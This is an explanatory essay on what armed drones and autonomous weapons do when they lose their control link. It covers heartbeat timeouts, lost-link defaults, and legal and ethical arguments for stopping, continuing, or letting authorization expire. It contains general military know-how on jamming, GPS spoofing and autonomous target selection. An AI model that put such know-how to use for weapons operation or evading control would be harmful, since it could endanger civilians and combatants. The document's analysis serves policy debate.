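# What armed autonomous systems do when they lose contact, and authority that expires unless renewed

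## What happens when an armed drone loses its link

People steer or supervise armed drones and ground robots from a distance, usually by radio, and this connection (the link) sometimes fails. Lost link is the state in which a system no longer receives messages from its operators. Nobody can send it new instructions then, so its builders and users have to decide in advance whether it will fly home, circle and wait, come down, or carry on with the attack. The behavior they program for this case is its default.

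Unarmed drones also need a default for when they lose their link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a 2012 student project for the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, describes how the aircraft generally follows a pre-programmed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. Manufacturers and operators used different procedures at the time, so air traffic controllers had more trouble predicting where a cut-off aircraft would go. An armed drone also raises the question of whether it may still fire after losing contact, and in war the enemy has good reason to break the link on purpose.

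### What the link carries and why it fails

Traffic on the link runs both ways. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (Koubâa, Allouch and colleagues, 2019) surveys a message format that many small drones share and sorts its messages into two classes. Command messages go up to the aircraft, with instructions to take off, land, go to a point or fly a list of points. State messages come down with the aircraft's identity, position, speed and altitude. Video also comes down, often on a separate channel, and may matter most for an armed drone because operators commonly pick targets from it.

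One direction of a link can therefore fail while the other still works. The operator may still have a clear picture from an aircraft that no longer receives commands, or may lose the picture while commands still get through. Only the first case is lost link in the sense above, but an operator who can send commands and see nothing is not in a much better position to approve an attack.

Distance is the most obvious cause of a lost link. Koubâa and colleagues compare radios with ranges from 50 metres (Bluetooth) through 500 metres (a common hobby radio) to more than 40 kilometres, and warn that real range depends heavily on the surroundings, noise and antennas. Hills and buildings block the signal, and so does the curve of the Earth when an aircraft is low and far enough away. Large military drones get round this by relaying the signal through satellites, which adds more equipment that can break.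 Equipment can fail at either end of the link, as when a radio dies, an antenna comes loose or a ground station crashes.

The link can also be lost to jamming, in which a transmitter sends out so much radio noise that the drone's receiver can't read the operator's signal. Whichever transmitter is nearer the drone, the jammer's or the operator's, has the advantage. A drone on its way to attack is usually flying away from its operator and towards the enemy, so the link tends to be weakest around the time the operator most wants it.

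### Losing the link and losing position

Losing satellite navigation is different from losing the link, though the two are often confused. A drone works out its position from signals that satellites broadcast (GPS is the American system). It doesn't need an operator for this, so it can fly home alone if the link fails and GPS still works. If only GPS fails, a pilot can often bring the aircraft back using the video.

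A drone that has lost both its control link and satellite navigation can fall back on inertial sensors. These accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's movements, which its software adds to the last known position to estimate where it is. Small errors accumulate, so the aircraft may eventually be far from its estimated position. Some drones can correct this drift by comparing camera images with a stored map. A drone that can't may be unable to follow an order to return to base. An enemy can jam both signals at once or broadcast false satellite signals (spoofing), which is arguably worse because the aircraft then flies to the wrong place without detecting the error.

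### Heartbeat, timeout and a worked example

Radio links often drop messages, so one missing message doesn't show that the link is lost. Engineers use a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still in contact. A drone that uses MAVLink generally sends one to its ground station every second, and the ground station can send its own to the drone. The receiver measures the time since the last heartbeat. If that time reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the software treats the link as lost and starts the default.

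A timeout detects that the drone has stopped receiving a signal, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a hill, a broken antenna, a jammer or the operator's death. Its length is a compromise, since a short timeout triggers the drone's default lost-link behavior at every brief radio dropout and a long one leaves the drone acting on old orders.

The receiver also needs proof of who sent a heartbeat. The first version of MAVLink had a checksum, which catches accidental corruption but not forgery. Koubâa and colleagues explain that the second version offers an optional signature made with a secret key, plus a time stamp, so that the receiver can reject forged messages and replays of old ones. A camera drone can do without this protection, but it is essential if the heartbeat renews a weapon's permission to attack.

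Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, published a complete lost-link procedure for an unarmed aircraft. Their project, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was about making safety-critical software cheaper to certify. As a test case they wrote a safety module for a small helicopter drone that flies a surveillance route in a simulator. It works like this:

1. The module receives no heartbeat from the ground station for three seconds. At one heartbeat a second, that is about three missed in a row.
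2. The aircraft flies to a rally point and hovers there. Planners choose rally points before take-off, inside the permitted flying area and at places where radio contact is normally good.
3. For five seconds it tries to reconnect. If it fails, it returns to the launch site and the mission is over.
4. If it succeeds, it adds one to a count of interruptions and resumes the mission. At the third interruption it goes home even though the link has come back, because the design by then treats the link as unreliable.

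The aircraft flies to the rally point to try to regain the link as well as to wait. This makes sense if it lost the link by flying behind a hill or out of range. If a jammer covers the rally point too, the move would achieve little, and the aircraft would go home a little later.

The same module handles loss of GPS by different rules. After three seconds without a signal, the aircraft hovers for five more. If the signal does not return, the aircraft flies back on inertial sensors alone to the last route point it completed, lands there, reports its position and ends the mission. The designers preferred that point to a rally point because the aircraft was more likely to pick up GPS there.

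They also ranked the emergencies in case several happen at once: low battery first, then loss of GPS, then leaving the permitted area, and lost link last. An aircraft that has lost both GPS and the link therefore lands at or near its last route point instead of heading home, and nobody receives its report of where it landed unless the link has recovered.

That order reflects how Shankar and colleagues rank the drone's aims, with staying inside the safe area and not crashing above finishing the route. This ranking is hard to dispute for a drone carrying a camera but much more open to dispute for an armed one, because people can also die when an attack doesn't happen.

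### The defaults open to an armed system

When an armed system loses its link, it needs instructions for where to go and what it may shoot at. The table lists the main defaults for each.

| Default | Movement after the timeout | Permission to fire after the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to the launch site or another set place | None |
| Loiter | Circles or waits at a set place for the link to recover, until a time or fuel limit | None |
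| Hold fire while continuing to move or observe | Keeps to its route and may go on recording | None |
| Land or self-destroy | Comes down at once, or destroys itself | None |
| Continue against a target already selected | Completes its approach | Only the target that an operator selected before the loss |
| Continue and select new targets | Keeps to its route or search area | Any target that fits criteria set before launch |

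The pairings in the table are the usual ones, but the engineering doesn't require them. Two drones that have lost their links could fly identical circles over the same valley, one waiting for its operator without permission to fire and the other allowed to attack any enemy radar that switches on. "Loiter" describes both. Similarly, a ground robot could drive back towards its own lines while still permitted to shoot, which would make "return" a far less cautious default than it sounds.

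The second column shows the weapon's permission state, which is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. This concept fits with the US Department of Defense's main directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. One entry in such a vector can hold the movement setting and another the permission.

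A drone may also be capable of more than it is permitted to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but an operator still has to approve each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If a drone like this loses contact, it cannot attack as long as its lost-link program keeps the approval requirement, but it could attack without an operator's approval if the program drops it.

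Engineers and strategists call a system fail-safe if its designers arranged for a failure or loss of contact to lead to no attack, as in the first four rows. They call it fail-deadly if a failure or loss of contact leads to an attack or leaves one possible, as in the last two. "Safe" refers only to the attack, so a fail-safe drone can still come down on somebody's roof or land intact in front of the enemy.

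"Fail-safe" is also used, confusingly, for mechanisms that enable manual control. A defence bill that a US Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026 would require fail-safe mechanisms of this kind, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Manual control from a distance needs a working link, so a weapon could have such a mechanism and still be fail-deadly once the enemy jams the link.

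### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The last two rows of the table differ in who picks the target, which is also the main distinction in US policy. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to the more familiar phrases "human in the loop" and "human out of the loop". It also notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief, and that much of their appeal is for use where communications are poor or absent.

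"Human on the loop" falls between the two phrases. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, a system that selects targets itself but lets operators step in and stop an engagement. Operators lose that ability when the link is lost. The weapon still meets the definition, which depends on how its makers designed it, but in practice no one is on the loop any longer unless the weapon's default on losing contact also halts the attack.

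Both of the "continue" rows describe real weapons. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds or is given a target and then crashes into it. Early versions had terminal guidance, meaning onboard steering for the last part of an attack, and Just Security reports that they could pursue a selected target even after the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal.

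The oldest clear case in the bottom row is the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radars on its own. A recent one is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a disputed case. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, rejects that.

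Losing the link makes the distinction between the rows harder to maintain. The directive allows a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful that they are still attacking what the commander selected. Nobody can check with the commander when the link is down, so the software must already specify whether the scattered tanks still count as the selected group.

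These definitions may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use. The directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. By this it means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not ruling out engagements altogether. This leaves room to argue that a weapon that always holds fire when cut off also fails, because it may not meet the mission's objectives.

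### Three positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about the right default. Some think a weapon that has lost contact should return, loiter or hold fire, because no human can call off the attack anymore. Others think it should continue, at least against targets a commander has already approved, because otherwise anyone with a jammer could stop the attack.

A third group would use an expiring authorization, under which permission to attack ends at a set time unless a fresh, authenticated message renews it. Computer scientists call such a grant a lease. A drone that loses contact halfway through the period may still attack until the time runs out. After that, it must follow one of the behaviors in the first four rows of the table, whether or not it has reached its target.

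## The case for stopping: return, loiter or hold fire

An order to attack rests on facts about who is in an area and what they are doing there. People who want a weapon to stop attacking when it loses contact argue that these facts go out of date while it flies, that nobody can update it, and that a wrongful strike is a worse mistake than a missed one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has set out the legal argument at length. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, adds a moral argument. Some US defence officials reached a similar conclusion out of concern about hitting the wrong target.

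### How an order goes stale

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives examples of how quickly a lawful target can stop being one. The law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so a person's status "may change within seconds". A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds the case of a bus that has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

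Some targets keep their status while the situation around them changes. If a column of refugees stops next to a tank, the tank is still a military target, but attacking it may now kill far more civilians than the commander expected. A ceasefire can withdraw permission for every target at once, even if none of them has moved.

Targets also move. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the early example of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s. The missile flew to its target's expected position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. A ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles.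 After an hour the circle is four times as large, and the missile might find another ship inside it instead.

The ICRC concludes that changes in the situation pose a significant risk of invalidating the legal judgements a user made when activating the weapon. The risk grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of events. In the ICRC's view, instructions given before an attack are not enough on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

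An operator who has lost contact with a weapon can't cancel its attack. An earlier ICRC paper lists what a human supervisor needs to step in: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link. Losing the link removes the mechanism and often much of the awareness. An operator may hear from another unit that a bus has stopped beside the target and still be unable to call off the attack.

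The ICRC doubts that a weapon could notice the change by itself when the target is a person. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous. Some governments read it as surrender and others as a wish to talk, so a programmer would have to choose a meaning that states disagree about. Objects are easier to recognize, though software is much less likely to confuse a submarine with a merchant ship than an army's pickup with a fleeing family's similar one.

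Some weapons attack anything in a chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years before the article. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. A commander who uses such a weapon without a link has to be sure before launch that no protected person will enter the area until the weapon has finished.

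Stop Killer Robots argues that no machine can "understand what it means to be in a state of war" or to end a human life, so a human has to make the decision to kill. Better sensors wouldn't remove this objection. It counts heavily against a weapon that has lost contact and goes looking for new targets. It counts less against one that is finishing an attack on a target an operator has just picked, because a human made that decision. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes weapons that only lock on to a target chosen in advance. For those, the case for stopping has to rest mostly on how outdated the choice has become.

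### Why a wrongful strike counts for more

An army that misses a chance to destroy a tank today can often try again tomorrow with another drone, but it can't bring back the passengers of a bus it hits by mistake. The case for stopping when a weapon loses contact depends heavily on this difference.

Let *p* be the chance that the strike has become wrong since the operator approved it. Let *B* be the benefit of a good strike, *H* the harm of a wrongful one, and *r* the share of the benefit that the army can still get by trying again later. Holding fire is then the better choice whenever

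*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *B*

The left side is the expected harm from continuing, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. Suppose a wrongful strike does five times as much harm as a good strike does good. If the army can recover 80% of the benefit later, holding fire is better once *p* passes about 4%. If it can recover none, the threshold rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure *B* against *H*. But the example shows that one can favour stopping without believing that weapons that lose contact usually hit the wrong target, as long as most targets can be struck later.

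After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but the military never fielded it. According to CNAS, defense leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or lasted longer. A data link could have let the weapon check with an operator, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

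Work defends autonomous functions in weapons, so this account doesn't come from an opponent. But it is evidence only of what officials feared, because the weapon was never used in war and nobody knows how often it would have been wrong.

### One error, many weapons

A hundred copies of one program can all make the same mistake within a few minutes, which a hundred soldiers rarely do. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, asked people to imagine a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports. The weapon starts striking all the buses over a wide area, and the user can't intervene.

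Suppose an army launches 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, it should expect about one wrongful strike. If they all come from a shared flaw that shows up in 1% of operations, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance of 100 wrongful strikes. Operators who see the first wrongful strike can call off the remaining weapons if the links still work. But a single jammer may have cut off the whole group at once, in which case the weapons will keep repeating the error.

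This is partly why the campaigners want limits on scale as well as on time. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls for users to be able to limit where and for how long a weapon operates. Roos Boer of the Dutch peace group PAX, speaking for the campaign in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), also backed limits on target types and the scale of operation. Human Rights Watch (2026), a co-founder of the campaign, wants states to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" in the draft text they are discussing at the UN.

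A weapon that has lost its link fails that last test until contact returns. Where supervision and intervention aren't feasible, the ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or neutralize itself. A 1907 treaty already required some sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The ICRC does not specify how soon after losing contact the weapon must do this, so designers can choose among stopping defaults.

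### What each stopping default costs

Designers of civil drones often use several defaults in order. The surveillance helicopter, for example, hovers at a rally point before it goes home. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) describes a similar sequence for a seven-kilogram drone that would carry medical equipment over a city. As a last resort, the drone stops its engines and opens a parachute. An armed system can use much the same sequence, but the consequences are different.

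Returning saves the aircraft, and flying back towards the operator often restores the link. But the aircraft must be able to determine its position, and an enemy who can track it may follow it to the launch site and the people there. Planners can choose a different landing site if someone can get there to collect the aircraft.

Loitering keeps the aircraft near its task while the link has time to recover, which suits a short dropout. But it uses fuel or battery power, and an aircraft circling in one place is an easier target than one passing through. Loitering also doesn't determine how the flight ends, so the aircraft always needs a second default for when fuel or battery power runs low.

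An aircraft that holds fire but continues on its route can still record pictures or relay messages between units still in range. The pictures may be no help until the aircraft returns or the link recovers, and meanwhile it flies deeper into danger. Soldiers on the ground also can't tell by looking at it that it won't shoot.

Self-destruction keeps the enemy from capturing the weapon and studying or reusing it, but the wreckage and explosives still fall on whatever is below. Guerin and colleagues calculate that even their unarmed drone, falling from 120 metres, would hit the ground at about 48 metres a second. A parachute greatly reduces the danger to a person underneath, but a drone that drifts onto a busy road could still cause a crash that kills several people. A warhead increases these dangers. A weapon that disarms itself and lands whole does not explode, but someone may find it, still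 full of explosives, and not know that it is disarmed.

Many loitering munitions can't return to base when they lose contact. They are built to crash into a target, so their makers leave out landing gear and parachutes and use the weight for fuel and explosives. They can also fly too far out to have enough fuel to get back. Even when a munition could get back, its crew may not want it to unless they can be sure it has disarmed itself, because it would come down near them with a live warhead. Some models can land and fly again, but the rest could only fly to an empty place and crash.

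### Forty minutes in the air

In this example, a loitering munition has 40 minutes of endurance and needs 10 minutes to reach its search area. It loses contact over that area at minute 15, before an operator has approved any target. In the table, the link is assumed to come back at minute 20, and the first row applies only to a model that can land.

| Default | What the munition does from minute 15 | What the operator can do at minute 20 |
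|---|---|---|
| Return | Heads home, where it would land at minute 25 | Send it back. It arrives at minute 25 and has 5 minutes there before it must leave again |
| Loiter | Circles near the search area without permission to fire | Look at fresh video and approve an attack, with 20 minutes of flight left |
| Hold fire and continue | Flies its search route and records, without permission to fire | The same, and also review what it recorded during the gap |
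| Self-destroy | Destroys itself at once | Nothing. The last 25 minutes of endurance are gone |

For a five-minute gap, loitering or holding fire looks clearly better than the other two. If the link never comes back, the ranking changes. A returning munition gets home at minute 25 and can fly again. A loitering munition that can land has to leave by minute 30 to get home, while a one-way model runs out of power at about minute 40 and has to neutralize or destroy itself before then. A sensible program might therefore loiter for a few minutes, then go home or disarm.

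A munition allowed to keep searching for targets could still attack at minute 39, using instructions that nobody had been able to correct for 24 minutes. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could have gone 24 kilometres in that time, or unloaded its soldiers and picked up civilians.

### When holding fire costs lives

The choice is harder if the munition was circling above a patrol under attack. The patrol may not survive until a second attempt, so *r* in the formula is close to zero. *B* is now the soldiers' lives, and their deaths would be as irreversible as those of the bus passengers. If *B* is as large as *H*, holding fire is better only when the strike is more likely than not to be wrong.

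Supporters of stopping can reply that killing the wrong people is worse than failing to prevent the enemy from killing. Many people share that intuition, but a commander also owes something to the soldiers on the ground. I think the better reply is a practical one. A commander who knows the weapon will stop can keep artillery or a second drone ready, but no backup can undo a strike on the wrong bus. However, a small unit may have nothing else to call on.

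Missile defence is an even harder case for those who favour stopping. According to CNAS, the American Patriot and Aegis systems have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. If a remote launcher of this kind lost contact and held fire, it would let the missiles through. The argument from stale information is also weak here, because an incoming missile won't surrender or pick up civilians after contact is lost. The ICRC itself treats missiles as among the less risky targets for autonomous weapons. The remaining danger is to friendly or civilian aircraft in the same airspace, which is a stronger reason to want a human override than to switch the defence off.

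Work also rejects any general rule that humans must always be able to deactivate a weapon, calling it "neither realistic nor desirable". One American bomb releases 40 submunitions that each pick out a vehicle within seconds, and supervising them individually would take 40 operators. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might do more damage around the target. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The objection is fair for the last few seconds of an attack, but the munition in the example had 25 minutes left.

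## The case for continuing the mission

People who want a weapon to continue its mission after losing its link point out that armed forces already use weapons that stay beyond recall for much longer than an artillery shell does. They argue that the commander's approval of the attack is the decision that matters, and that a broken radio does not change the target. They also note that armies expect soldiers who are cut off to keep working towards the commander's goal, and they would give machines a narrower version of the same order.

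Proponents see continuing the mission as urgent because jamming can cut off contact. *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection* (Collins, 2026) quotes Andreas Hellander of the Swedish AI company Scaleout: "Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity". Petraeus, a retired US general, and Flanagan predict in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it* that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

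### Weapons nobody can call back

A soldier using an anti-tank missile such as the American Javelin locks its seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover. The missile then steers itself for the few seconds until it hits. Soldiers call this fire-and-forget, and it works without a link that could be lost.

Cruise missiles fly for much longer, sometimes more than an hour, to a place that planners chose before launch. Some newer models can receive a new target in flight, but navies and air forces used earlier ones for decades without that option. Crews can launch the Harpy, the Israeli radar hunter, without even knowing where the enemy's radars are or whether any will switch on. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source.

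US policy allows fire-and-forget weapons. The Department of Defense directive counts fire-and-forget homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will find only targets an operator selected, and it doesn't require contact during the flight. Drone makers also use the term. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the US company Auterion, told Ars Technica that an operator can fly a drone by hand, designate a target up to half a mile away and then switch to "fire-and-forget terminal guidance mode".

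Supporters can argue for consistency. Suppose a commander may lawfully attack a tank half a mile away with a missile that has no radio link. A drone that loses its link at the same distance from the same tank is in much the same position. It would be odd to forbid the drone's attack only because someone could have called it off a minute earlier. Such a ban might also encourage manufacturers to leave the link out, and then nobody could call off an attack even when a radio would have worked.

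Supporters of continuing the mission can also use the formula for holding fire. The chance that a strike has become wrong, *p*, keeps growing at about the same pace after the radio fails, but the operator can no longer notice that the strike has become wrong and step in. If the weapon is ten seconds from a tank that the operator has just seen, there is very little time for anything to change. This argument is good for short flights, but it weakens with every minute that the weapon stays in the air.

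### Orders for units that are cut off

An army platoon can usually continue its mission when its radio fails, because its orders include the commander's intent. This states the result the commander wants and the key tasks that lead to it, so that the platoon can adapt when the plan breaks down or it can't reach headquarters. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, proposes something similar for drones. Matthew Corbett, an army intelligence officer, concentrates on the key tasks because they are the easiest part of an intent to translate into instructions for a machine.

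Corbett's example is a ground unit that has to find certain enemy systems, which planners have ranked by importance, in areas marked on a map. The unit launches its drones, and jamming soon cuts them off. They then revert to the stored tasks:

1. Each drone flies to the marked areas in order. If it has no GPS, it estimates its position from inertial sensors and from its surroundings.
2. Its software compares the video with the list of enemy systems.
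3. If it finds a match, it calculates the object's map coordinates.
4. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until contact returns. It then sends the coordinates and receives new tasks.

In Corbett's example, the drone keeps observing and never fires. Artillery would probably strike the target later, after people had received the coordinates. The example therefore supports continuing a mission much more than it supports continuing an attack, although Corbett allows that destroying a target could itself be a key task, subject to existing policy.

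Petraeus and Flanagan also apply the idea to attacks. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, a Ukrainian summary of their essay, commanders would have to program geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions. They would also have to specify forbidden actions and what the system should do in unanticipated conditions.

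A commander might want to keep enemy armour away from a bridge until friendly troops have crossed it, which should be by 06:00. The table shows how that intent might translate into limits on a weapon.

| Limit | What the commander wants | What the weapon can check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Protect the approach to the bridge | Whether the target's estimated position is inside a boundary on the map |
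| Time | Attack only until the troops are across | Whether the clock has reached 06:00 |
| Target type | Stop vehicles that threaten the crossing | Whether an object looks like a tank or another listed vehicle |
| Abort conditions | Stop if the attack becomes wrong or pointless | Whether a listed condition has occurred, such as a doubtful match or an uncertain position |

The last two columns differ in every row. If the troops finish crossing at 05:30, the weapon can keep attacking for another half hour with no purpose. A cautious commander would choose tighter limits, but those limits could stop the weapon too early if the crossing is late.

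Pre-delegation is authority that commanders give in advance, for use if their subordinates or machines can't reach them. Governments have faced a far more dangerous version of it with nuclear weapons. The limits on the weapon at the bridge also determine when it has to stop. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that the US directive requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to terminate it or get further input from an operator. A weapon with no link can't get that input, so it has to terminate the engagement. Even a weapon set to continue by default therefore needs to be set to stop when it reaches its limits.

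### Three ways of continuing

Continuing the mission can mean finishing an attack on a target an operator chose, attacking members of a group an operator chose, or finding new targets inside a permitted area. The arguments from missiles and from commander's intent don't support all three equally.

The early Switchblade 600 could continue an attack after its link failed, pursuing a target that had already been selected. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted it by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. A person had therefore chosen the target moments before, and a failed link removed only the last part of the supervision. This is very close to firing a homing missile. The Department of Defense drew a similar line in its 2012 directive. If communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms were to engage only targets that an operator had already selected.

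A weapon that attacks within a chosen group must also select individual targets. In Operation Spiderweb, the drones' onboard vision could identify and prioritize targets within the groups that operators had selected. Leaving that selection to the weapon is fairly easy to defend when the group is a row of aircraft on an enemy airfield, because the aircraft are close together and little else there could be mistaken for them. It is harder to defend when the group is a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm hunted the tanks individually and made an unlawful strike.

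In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software found its own target. It flew over a snow-covered range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. The test became widely known only in September, when Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone had relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that report, adds that people set the parameters and a user pressed a button to start. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

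The link stayed up throughout, so this tested target selection, not lost link. It showed that a small drone can carry software that chooses a target without an operator's help. It didn't show what would happen if jamming also disturbed the drone's navigation, or if the permitted area contained a civilian digger. The ten-drone attack near Bakhmut would be closer to a lost-link case, since the drones reportedly cut their own link before searching, but Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

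### Where the missile comparison weakens

A tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 15 seconds and 20 kilometres in half an hour. In open country, the area it could have reached after half an hour is 14,400 times as large as after 15 seconds. A homing missile launched at the tank has only a small area to search, but a loitering munition sent to find it half an hour later might encounter many other vehicles, and the people around the tank may have changed as well.

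Cruise missiles fly for a long time without supervision, but they usually attack a fixed place, such as a bunker or a runway, which planners can study beforehand and the missile doesn't have to search for. The surroundings can still change during the flight, so some risk remains. Cruise missiles are a precedent for a long flight to a known target, and homing missiles are a precedent for a short flight with little or no searching, but neither is much of a precedent for searching a wide area for a long time.

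The Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions, is the best example for people who favour letting weapons find new targets, but its targets are unusually easy to recognise. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of a military radar, and a radar that is transmitting is probably in use. A weapon that uses a camera to find armoured vehicles has to recognise them under mud and camouflage and distinguish them from wrecks and farm machinery. Even the Harpy's sensor can't detect whether there is a school next to the radar. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which would have searched for ground vehicles, is a less encouraging precedent because the US military decided against fielding it.

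### What a cut-off platoon can notice

The comparison with soldiers has a different weakness. Commander's intent is useful partly because it allows subordinates to abandon instructions that no longer serve the purpose. A platoon guarding the road to the bridge may see enemy crews leave their tanks with their hands up, or meet an unexpected column of refugees. It can work out that the commander wouldn't want an attack now. A weapon given the key tasks but not the purpose can stop only if someone anticipated the situation and made it an abort condition.

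Armies also limit who gets this freedom. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) discusses the US Army's doctrine for decentralised command, which depends on competence, trust and shared understanding as well as on intent. Commanders get to know their subordinates by training with them and seeing how they handle surprises. Testing can establish some of this for a machine, but mostly for the situations the testers thought to include.

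Supporters of continuing can fairly reply that soldiers who are cut off can be frightened, exhausted or vengeful, and don't always realize that a war is over either. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he took the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War for enemy tricks. A machine with a time limit would have stopped on time, which is a real advantage over people, but only because of the limit. A weapon without one could be worse than Onoda, because he stopped when his former commander came and talked to him, and nobody could stop the weapon that way.

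Petraeus and Flanagan think that waiting for approval loses wars, but they concede a larger danger. If one side's autonomous systems attack at machine speed, the other side's may respond in kind, and within minutes the fighting could escalate beyond what any commander intended. Lost links would make this harder to stop, because a commander who wanted to pull back might be unable to reach the weapons.

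### How far recognition and tight limits narrow the gap

Onboard recognition can replace part of what the operator did. If the software checks the target again just before impact, the weapon no longer depends entirely on an old report. Tight limits reduce how much the situation can change and how many wrong objects the weapon can encounter.

There is practical evidence for onboard target recognition. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that onboard systems can lock on to targets up to two kilometres away and ease the burden on operators. This mainly supports letting a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person picked, because keeping a camera on a vehicle is much easier than deciding which vehicle to attack. For the harder task, the evidence from the Swedish test is one successful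 strike on a test range, which can't establish an error rate.

The size of the area matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program recognizes a tank 90% of the time and mistakes 2% of other large vehicles for tanks. In an area with one tank and five other vehicles, it will average 0.9 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so one match in ten is wrong. In an area with one tank and 100 other vehicles, it will average 0.9 correct matches and 2 false ones, so about 69% of its matches are wrong. A program that does well on a small test range can therefore be dangerous over a town, even if its error rates are the same as in the test.

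Oktenli suggests varying the permission by target. A weapon might still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other types would require fresh confirmation from outside. Oktenli accepts that an enemy will use jamming to create an area safe from attack if it can, but replies that keeping full authority when the evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Varying the permission is better than treating every target alike, though it requires reliable sensors and a commander who knows in advance which targets can safely be left to those sensors.

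The limits also depend on equipment that jamming can disrupt. If a drone without GPS has drifted a kilometre from its estimated position, it could attack outside the permitted area while its software records a position inside it. Corbett wrote in 2025 that the necessary technologies existed but that no single military drone combined them, and that research had not yet integrated navigation without GPS with target recognition.

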